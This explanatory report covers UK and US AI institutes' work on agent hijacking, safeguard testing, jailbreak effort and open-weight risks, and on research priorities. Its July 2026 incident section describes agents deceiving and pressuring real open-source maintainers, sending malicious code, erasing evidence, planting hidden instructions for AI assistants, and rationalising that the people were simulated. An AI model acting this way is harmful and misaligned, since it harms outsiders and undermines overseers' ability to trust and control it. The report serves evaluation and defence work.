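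CAISI and UK AISI later worked on a competition with many more attackers, together with Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming contests. More than 400 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and some attempts succeeded against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

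These lower rates are not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 81 per cent, which is for a single polished attack. The competition counted all the failed attempts people made while developing a working attack. Once someone has found an attack that works, others can copy it. The competition is therefore better for comparing models and finding new weaknesses than for estimating how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

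The British and American approaches differ mainly in whether the agent's operator is the attacker or the victim. British cyber ranges test how well an agent can carry out attacks for its operator, so a better agent is more dangerous. American hijacking tests check whether an agent will follow an attacker's instructions and harm its operator. The two countries' work has overlapped, since British staff wrote the attacks for the American study, and the International Network's exercise on agents included both kinds of task.

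### What a pass rate hides

Two agents can each solve 60 per cent of a set of hacking tasks in very different ways. One may find the flaws the testers intended, while the other guesses passwords the testers forgot to change. Agents can also fail for different reasons, such as refusing the task, running out of tokens, misreading an error message or giving up one command away from the answer.

Transcript analysis means studying the record of everything an agent wrote and did, including the tools it used and the results it received. The 2025 agenda calls for both people and software to do this. Since then, AISI has released a tool called Inspect Scout and published a step-by-step method for using it. A newer tool, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to examine more closely and check their interpretation against the original record.

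The main problem is that a single run can produce more text than a person could read in a day, so evaluators increasingly use language models for the first reading. After four incidents in its own cyber evaluations, Anthropic scanned old transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

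That is useful evidence, but each stage can miss things. The first finds only the signs that somebody thought to list. The second uses a model to judge models from the same family, so it may make similar mistakes. Having people read a random sample of the transcripts that neither stage flagged would give some idea of how much the search missed.

### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI learned how much transcripts matter when it had to investigate what its own agents had done. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. They tested seven models in 122 runs. The models had internet access and ran without the filters developers normally use to block cyberattacks. Both choices were common practice because testers wanted to know the most a model could do.

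On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun on 25 July.

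The investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. Such actions occurred in about 21 per cent of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 3 per cent of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort and the runs were not independent. Some later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left on GitHub.

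In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting its code change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files containing malicious code and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read its work. A human maintainer rejected the change. The institute found no evidence of harm, but says that in several cases the attack failed narrowly and only because someone was careful.

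No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's systems, because the testers had already given the agents a way onto the internet. In Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, Anthropic says that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, and that a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

The technical report names five possible contributing factors, according to Out-Law. The ones that AISI discusses publicly include the following:

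- the agents kept looking for new routes when the task was difficult
- errors in some prompts made the task seem impossible without going beyond its limits
- the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran
- nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or what they could do online

None of these is a full explanation. Some agents attacked real people even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. Clear instructions might have helped, but most people would not expect to have to tell an assistant not to defraud strangers.

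### Did the agent know that the people were real?

The first evidence was mixed on whether the agent knew the developers were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. If that was an honest mistake, telling the agent that the developers were real might be enough to prevent it.

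UK AISI tested this in simulated copies of the evaluation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, but the model attacked just as often.

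*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. When it continued with the task, it often argued on invalid grounds that the people were simulated. According to The Indian Express, it never made the opposite mistake of giving a faulty argument that simulated people were real. UK AISI calls this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the reasoning is biased towards a conclusion that lets the model carry on.

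The finding complicates every test run in a simulation. When a model does something harmful and its reasoning includes the claim that nothing is real, a developer can argue that it would behave better outside the simulation. The July case is a counterexample, because the model reasoned this way about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, because someone reading the model's reasoning might mistake a harmful action for a harmless one.

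For its own analysis, Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of the repeats, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This is strong evidence that the models differ at that point, but it doesn't show how often each would reach that point by itself, which also affects the risk. Anthropic added that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

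The British researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so the weakness is not unique to Mythos 5. In a separate simulation that AISI reported in September, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests examine whether an agent will attack outsiders without being told to, which neither the cyber ranges nor the hijacking study was designed to show.

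### Secure test environments

UK AISI had been researching containment for about a year before the July incident. It released a toolkit for building sandboxes in August 2025, and in March 2026 it published SandboxEscapeBench, the first systematic test of whether agents can break out of them. In early July it used leading models to search its own research platform for configuration errors, and presented this as a cybersecurity exercise. This work was mainly about keeping agents inside their sandboxes, but the incident showed that even a sandbox agents can't break out of gives little protection if they are allowed to use the internet.

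The institute has since reworked its security, sandboxing and monitoring. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that future evaluations will run without internet access, but in its own incident report the institute promised only that staff would have to justify access each time. It also planned an independent review by METR.

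The American incident practices of October 2026 cover many of the same weaknesses. The table sets the two responses beside what happened in July.

| Weakness in July | AISI's planned response | Advice from NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could reach the open internet | Detailed network controls, and a reason for any access | A strict list of approved addresses where possible, through a monitored gateway |
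| Nobody was watching the runs live | Monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen | Ways to block or stop an agent rapidly |
| Agents had no clear limits | No specific change listed | Instructions that state the task's scope and restrictions |
| Some tasks seemed impossible | Checks that the intended solution works | No close match |
| Later agents reused what earlier ones had left | No specific change listed | Single-use systems, and limits on communication between agents |

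The practices also cover what to do after an alarm. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies advise organisations to have a shutdown policy in case a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it, and to preserve the model's weights and the test environment for investigators. Before restarting any agent, organisations should check that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. The agencies also recommend giving outsiders a way to report problems. In July, the maintainer who received the malicious code had no reason to suspect that it came from a government institute's test.

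NIST's workshop on incidents drew more than 400 participants in May, two months before the British incident. The emphasis on agents that go beyond their instructions is now much clearer. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may split its main incident-response guide into two parts, one for cyberattacks involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. This is a good argument for automatic shutdown, but a system that stops too many harmless runs would make long evaluations hard to finish.

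Tighter controls also make a test less like a real attack. Testers could copy useful websites into the simulation, but they would have to guess what the agent might need. They could instead allow real access and have a monitor approve each request, which is slower and depends on the monitor recognising harmful requests. UK AISI wants its new network controls to keep its cyber ranges realistic, and it will have to compare scores under the old and new conditions to check whether they do.

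## How do the institutes assess safeguards?

Institutes test safeguards by having skilled people attack them and recording how much time, skill and inside knowledge each attack took. UK AISI's results show that protection varies widely between systems and that open-weight models are the hardest to protect.

### Why "no jailbreak found" can mean little

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found only a weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well its safeguards resist attack. Models' scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks safeguards depend mostly on how much work the developer puts into them, so testers have to measure safeguards separately from capability.

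A failed attack is hard to interpret unless the testers report how much effort they made. Suppose a skilled tester needs 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. Five testers who each search for eight hours, or 40 hours in total, have about a one-in-three chance of finding it (1 − e^−0.4). In the other two-thirds of cases, the developer could truthfully announce that experts had found no jailbreak. After release, thousands of users could easily spend more than 40 hours in total searching for it.

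The testers' skill and access also matter. If experts fail even with the safeguard's design documents and an unprotected copy of the model to practise on, that is fairly strong evidence that a novice would fail too. If people with no relevant experience fail using the public website, that shows very little about what an expert could do.

### Five steps for developers

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a process for developers:

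1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming. For example, a policy that bans cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from using the system at all, and others keep these protections working over time.
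3. Gather evidence, for example from red teaming, existing sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or check the developer's own.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why. The institute sees value in letting outsiders criticise this reasoning and in publishing a version without the sensitive details.

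The first step is needed because a filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a criminal group. A claim that the filter "works" is too vague to test until the developer specifies which attackers it should stop.

The five-step process doesn't specify how strong safeguards must be, so a company could follow it fully and still accept a weak result. In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addressed this problem. If developers choose a measure of safeguard strength and set a threshold for it, they can decide openly whether a test result is good enough for release.

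### From attack effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to assess safeguards, developed with UK AISI staff. In the example, an imaginary developer has an AI assistant that could, without safeguards, help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm from the assistant below a chosen limit, such as a number of deaths per year. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a serious attempt as one that lasts more than two weeks.

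Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red teamers then try to get the answers from the protected assistant, and the developer records how many answers each red teamer gets over time. When red teamers trigger the account rules, the developer tells them that they would have been banned but lets them continue after a time penalty, so that the test can keep running. The penalty is based on how long a separate team needed to get around the identity checks.

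The developer then estimates the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long different attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

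Safeguards reduce the risk by slowing attacks. A user who makes Q useful requests per day to the unprotected assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. If evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, the user needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success.

In an invented example, an attack needs 100 answers from an AI assistant. At two answers a day, it takes 50 days without safeguards, and the red team's results suggest that evading the safeguards would add 150 days. Ten people try each year. Four would keep going for 50 days but only one for 200, and anyone who finishes has a 10 per cent chance of success. The safeguards therefore cut the expected number of successful attacks from 0.4 a year to 0.1. If attackers would manage 0.02 a year without the assistant, the protected assistant adds 0.08. The developer multiplies this by the expected damage per successful attack and compares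 the result with its limit.

### What the argument depends on

The calculation's accuracy depends on its inputs, and the hardest one to estimate is probably how long would-be attackers would keep trying. If two of the ten people, rather than one, would keep trying for 200 days, the expected number of successes doubles. The developer relies on experts' estimates because nobody can survey people who plan to commit mass murder.

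The red team also has to be at least as good at evading safeguards as the novices it represents. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with proven skill, paying them well for success and giving them every resource a novice could obtain. Red teamers shouldn't own shares in the company, since they would profit if the model were found ready for release. Their requests must resemble those of a real attacker, and the model must behave in the test as it would in use.

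The developer must also react quickly enough when safeguards weaken. In the example, red teamers keep attacking after release, and the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access if the forecast risk rises too high. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the model's answers. This result depends on the settings they chose.

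The same reasoning could fail for faster harms. If an attacker needs only a few answers and can act on them the same day, a response within a month is far too late. Clymer and colleagues leave this question open. Their case also assumes that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices, so a developer worried about an expert group would need another argument. And it treats time as the only thing the assistant changes, although a very helpful assistant might also lead more people to try.

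Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false and recommend cautious values to compensate. But a developer whose estimates are so cautious that they always show danger may restrict harmless products. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so the final figure is most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

### How long does it take to break a safeguard?

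UK AISI found that models readily complied with the harmful agent tasks in *AgentHarm*, a set it released in 2025. That finding describes older models, because developers have since released several new generations. AISI also used the tasks, including some it had kept private, in its pre-deployment tests of safeguards. But a compliance rate on a fixed set of tasks doesn't show how much work a determined attacker would need to do to get past the safeguards.

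The Trends Report measures that work in hours of expert time. The table gives the time an expert needed to develop a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

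In the first comparison, the expert took roughly forty times as long to break the later system as the older one. The two attacks were about equally successful, at 98 and 89 per cent. The expert used a publicly known weakness against the older system but had to develop a new attack for the later one. A tester who stopped after five hours would have reported that the later system had no universal jailbreak.

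These individual comparisons don't show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger. Two recent systems from different providers also differed more than tenfold. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, partly because companies have built extra monitoring for it. Filters may also be easier to design where the requested information has few innocent uses.

Seven hours is still less than one working day, while the hypothetical novice in the safety case spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

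Expert hours may become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, testers also need to report its computing cost and how many attempts it made, because a developer can detect and ban an account that makes thousands of suspicious requests.

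### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

In September 2025, both companies described how the British and American institutes had tested their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking the company's protections against biological misuse in May. The tests covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. UK AISI had access to unreleased safeguards and to models without some of their usual restrictions, and it could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models.

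UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. The company changed how it configured its products and enforced its policies, and trained its filters further. By the end, UK AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full set of safeguards, and they triggered many warnings while developing their attacks. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test, but an ordinary user who triggered that many warnings would probably have been banned.

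CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent and found two new flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. The testers first thought other protections made the flaws useless, but with further work they developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both institutes' tests of its Constitutional Classifiers. The company fixed individual weaknesses and redesigned the structure of its safeguards after one universal jailbreak revealed a more general problem. It gave testers several versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully protected, and let them see the classifiers' scores during testing. Anthropic also values public bounty schemes,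 which attract a wider range of people, but thinks specialist teams are better at finding subtle weaknesses.

These accounts are good evidence that the tests led to repairs, but weaker evidence of how secure the products became. The companies wrote them, and neither reported how often the same attacks succeeded before and after the changes. Even those figures could overstate the improvement. OpenAI improved its monitors using jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, so the monitors should do better against those attacks than against new ones. A fair test would need new attacks, preferably from people who had not helped with the repairs.

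### Open-weight models

The AI Security Institute explains that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. Such a developer therefore cannot carry out the one-month response in the safety case.

Open release also has benefits. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists transparency, wider red teaming and less market concentration. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that survive release, and one of the most promising is to prevent a model from learning dangerous material.

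In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), from EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, removed text on dual-use biology from language models' training data and used proxy questions to test for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but kept their general abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge.

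AISI's October 2026 study of open protein models was less encouraging. The filtering was effective and selective, but it did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, so a developer who tested only the released version could greatly overestimate the safeguard.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, a paper on Scale AI's research site, reports a similar weakness. In some cases, fine-tuning quickly restored the excluded knowledge, and the filtered models may already have shown signs of dual-use ability. One possible explanation is that a biological model learns general patterns from harmless sequences that also apply to dangerous ones. A language model may be less able to infer a missing fact from unrelated text. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also used different models and tests.

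*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the research organisation GovAI, says that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from open biological models. A developer could instead keep a biological tool private and give access only to approved users. UK AISI has tested whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, controlling access to the original offers less protection.

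Even strong safeguards on closed models may mainly delay misuse. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so other developers eventually match the closed models, and some of them publish their weights. UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in cyber, so defenders may have only that long to prepare.

### British and American priorities

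The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has put more of its published work into general methods for judging misuse safeguards. Its tests are meant to inform governments about risks and to help developers improve their security, according to *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. By July 2026, the institute was also attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, partly to work out which problems remain unsolved.

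CAISI, the American centre, has put more weight on product security and measurement than the British institute has. NIST described the 2025 work with OpenAI and Anthropic as finding security issues and improving the measurement of AI security. The nearest American equivalent to the British principles is AI 800-1, the misuse guidelines that US AISI left in draft. The difference is only one of emphasis, since both institutes attacked Anthropic's filters and CAISI has measured how Chinese models respond to jailbreaks.

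Both institutes leave important details out of what they publish. UK AISI withholds the details of high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse, and the Trends Report does not name the models or companies in its safeguard comparisons. UK AISI says the report is meant to show general trends, not to rank developers. As a result, a hospital or bank choosing a model can learn that safeguards vary widely, but not which providers have weak ones.

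CAISI shared its test results with American companies confidentially, and NIST referred readers to the companies' own posts for details of the improvements made in 2025. Secrecy protects commercial information and gives a company time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. It may also help preserve voluntary access, since a company that expects public embarrassment has less reason to cooperate. The institutes could publish the hours spent on testing, the testers' level of access and the attacks' success rate after fixes without revealing how any attack worked.

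## Did research priorities follow political mandates?

Political mandates explain some changes in research priorities well, especially the American centre's work on Chinese models. They explain the rise of cyber testing and the spread of measurement science much less well, because both began before the political decisions that later supported them. In 2026, political control seems to have affected what the American centre could publish more than what it tested.

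### Three explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation for a change in priorities is a new mandate. If a mandate caused the change, the change should come soon after an order or a ministerial statement and match its wording. It should also stay within one country, because a British minister's instructions don't bind American staff, and any work the mandate rules out should stop.

Research priorities may also have shifted because the models changed. When a model easily passes an old test or does something alarming, testers need a new test whatever their government wants. If so, priorities should shift in several countries at about the same time, even if their mandates differ.

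The third explanation is practical. An institute's research is limited by what its staff know how to test, its budget and the models it can get. If these limits matter most, published work should follow hiring, budgets and access. A small institute would write guidance and test models that anyone can download, while better-funded institutes would run long human studies and build large simulations. Some stated priorities would produce no results for years.

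The effect of political mandates is hard to separate from other influences on research priorities. A frightening new model can lead a government to write a new mandate, and a minister can announce a priority that staff already had. The order of events helps, since a mandate is unlikely to have caused work that began long before it, but officials sometimes give instructions privately before they announce them.

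### Four cases

| Case | Began before | Began after | Stopped or missing | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK renaming, February 2025 | Move away from bias, first interest in crime | Criminal misuse team | Bias, but a year earlier | Mandate for the crime team, limited staff for bias |
| US re-establishment, June 2025 | Cyber, biology and chemistry tests, agent hijacking | Reports on Chinese models, tests of political narratives | Misuse guidelines, left in draft | Mandate |
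| Rise of cyber testing, 2026 | Hacking challenges, first cyber ranges | US plan for a classified benchmark | Some US publication | Models, helped by access |
| Spread of measurement science | Joint test of maths scores, British statistical tools | US guides to benchmarks and statistics | Network exercises, with none published since the July 2025 one | All three |

The UK institute had dropped bias from its plans by February 2024, under the previous government, so neither Peter Kyle's statement nor the change of government can explain that decision. Improvement in the models doesn't explain it either, since the bias persisted in newer image models. Limited resources are a better explanation, because the institute was still small and chose risks that suited its expertise. The institute's later renaming had a clearer effect on its crime research, which got its own team.

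**The US re-establishment.** CAISI's tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives are the best evidence in these four cases that a mandate created a new line of work. Nothing in US AISI's published plans had suggested such tests. The AI Action Plan called for them in July 2025, and CAISI published its first results about two months later.

The mandate also changed the centre's agreements with companies. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It said CAISI had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Action Plan. The new agreements support testing in classified environments.

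Many of the centre's methods continued, however. US AISI had published its agent hijacking study five months before the renaming. By March 2026, CAISI had built its own copy of a Google office suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files written by language models, and developed an automated red-teaming system. The system uses evolutionary search, which typically means keeping the most successful attacks, varying them and trying again. It measures how much searching is needed to exploit each model, and NIST reported that Chinese models were more vulnerable than American ones. CAISI inherited the question of how easily an attacker can hijack an agent from US AISI, but the comparison between countries served its new mandate.

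Names can be a poor guide to research priorities, as NIST's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations shows. NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name in May 2026, following the Action Plan. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of its six task groups would cover bias and limitations in generative tools, and another would cover chemical and biological security. Both subjects therefore remained part of the consortium's work after the change, at least formally. NIST has published no records of the consortium's meetings or results, so it is hard to tell how much work the groups do.

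By October, people from a consortium group on monitoring and containing agents had commented on the centre's incident practices. The group was not among the six announced in May. Its appearance fits the explanation based on models, since agents had attacked real organisations over the summer.

Advances in the models are the most convincing explanation for the priority given to cyber testing. The UK and US institutes had both tested models' hacking abilities since 2024, under different governments and different mandates. In March 2026, none of the models in UK AISI's published results could complete its simulated attack on a company network. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had done so, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. Such a test is much more useful to officials once some models succeed and others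 fail, because the results then help show which models to worry about.

The American order setting up early government access to powerful models came on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI had already included cyber in its April test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the order may have strengthened the focus on cyber but can't have started it.

Access also affected what the institutes could test and how quickly they could respond. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test Mythos for safety, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the two institutes ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, so the lack of biology results is weak evidence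 of their priorities.

Cyber work may also have grown less than the public record suggests, because institutes withhold more of their biology work than of their cyber work. An institute that divided its staff equally between the two would therefore still publish more reports on cyber.

The Action Plan probably increased American work on measurement science, but the British work shows that an institute could take up the subject without it. UK AISI released a statistical tool for evaluations in May 2025, two months before the plan called for better measurement. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had compared their maths scores in 2024. CAISI's main guides came later. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) dates CAISI's report on statistical models to February 2026.

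Each explanation has some support. Newer models cheat on tests and take actions that are hard to grade, which makes measurement more difficult. Guidance also costs less than large human studies. Governments that disagree about harms can still agree on methods, as they did in the International Network. The American justification for measurement research changed, although the statistical work itself could stay much the same. In 2024, NIST presented measurement as the foundation of AI safety, while the later Action Plan called for the consortium's measurement science to "promote the development of AI".

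### What happened to the American centre in 2026

In 2026, officials intervened in the centre's leadership and publications without changing its six written duties. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with the company at the time.

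His successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official indicated everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. Fall's departure is therefore much weaker evidence of political pressure than Burns's removal. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still in the role in November.

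In the spring, White House officials began restricting what CAISI could publish, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. They told the centre to take down its May announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI while they finished the executive order. In June, after Trump signed the order, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented it. CAISI continued to test models internally. The article relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, some of whom thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation.

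In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

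Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad if taken literally. NIST posted an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later, followed by one of GLM-5.3. The incident practices followed in October and the draft on uplift studies in late November, after the Associated Press article. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the centre finished its work on that model on 8 July, nine days before publication, so any approval it needed must have come fairly quickly.

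All the model assessments posted after the June instruction covered Chinese models, and the other documents posted were guidance. Most likely, the restriction applied mainly to American models or officials allowed exceptions for Chinese ones. Officials may instead have lifted a general ban and later imposed another, but that fits less well with the steady series of reports on Chinese models.

The lack of public reports on American models predates the June instruction, however. NIST's list of the centre's posts includes no full assessment of a new American model since the joint report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, although the list is incomplete. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models, but very few became public reports. This may be largely because companies want confidentiality.

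None of this shows that officials changed which dangers the centre tested for, but the interventions could still affect future priorities. Researchers who can't publish may leave, and outside scientists can't build on methods they never see. Frequent changes of director also make it harder to commit to a year-long study.

### How much do money and staff explain?

The American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's funding for this year at about $15 million, because it also counts a $10 million government loan spread over two years. It puts the British budget at almost six times the American one.

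These comparisons are more consistent than they look. Eight times $10 million is $80 million, and six times $15 million is $90 million, so both suggest that UK AISI spends about $80 million to $90 million a year. The New York Times reports £360 million (about $480 million) of British government backing, almost fifty times the American $10 million, but the British figure probably covers several years. At UK AISI's estimated rate of spending, it would last between five and six years.

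Staff numbers are less certain. The New York Times counted roughly 100 people at UK AISI in May 2026, while Japan's Cabinet Office counted more than 200 there in April. One figure may leave out some types of staff. Transformer says the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

The difference in resources is consistent with some of the difference in published work. UK AISI can study persuasion, alignment and AI's effects on society while also running large cyber tests. CAISI has published more guidance and more reports on open-weight models, which it can run without the developer's permission. But CAISI can also draw on experts at other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce, so its budget understates what the American government can do.

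Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that UK AISI has been more effective at finding weaknesses, but the companies wrote these documents and may have left out weaknesses that CAISI reported confidentially.

Both institutes have problems besides funding. UK AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down far more at AI companies. CAISI has skilled staff, including Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, but it has little power over decisions. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's export restrictions took the model offline. Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision, which it attributes to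 a struggle between presidential advisers, ministers and business leaders.

Several proposals in Congress would authorise more money for the American centre. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise its authorised funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow for now. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, more than UK AISI's estimated annual budget. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a budget.

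### Does closeness to the executive help or harm?

Critics of the reported White House arrangement fear that officials could change or withhold findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also thinks treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a result, but the risk remains because officials who can stop a report can suppress its findings without changing them.

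Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money by working closely with the White House. This is plausible, since, judging by Transformer's account, the centre's results seem to have had little influence when officials were deciding whether to restrict American models. Its reports could do more good if the president's advisers saw them before a decision than if the public read them afterwards.

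UK AISI is some evidence for this view. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director previously worked on AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute has influence across government and still publishes a great deal. But it keeps much of its work private, and in 2025 ministers told it which subjects to avoid. It also mostly tests American companies' models, so bad results are less likely to embarrass a British business that ministers want to promote.

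Closeness to industry is a separate problem. OpenAI defended CAISI when officials restricted its work, and both CAISI and UK AISI depend on companies for access, which may discourage them from publishing unwelcome findings. Personal investments can also create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute.

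One proposed solution is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that with the extra money the centre could do a little more of what it already does. A permanent role would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But unless the law also said when the centre must publish, officials could still keep its reports private.

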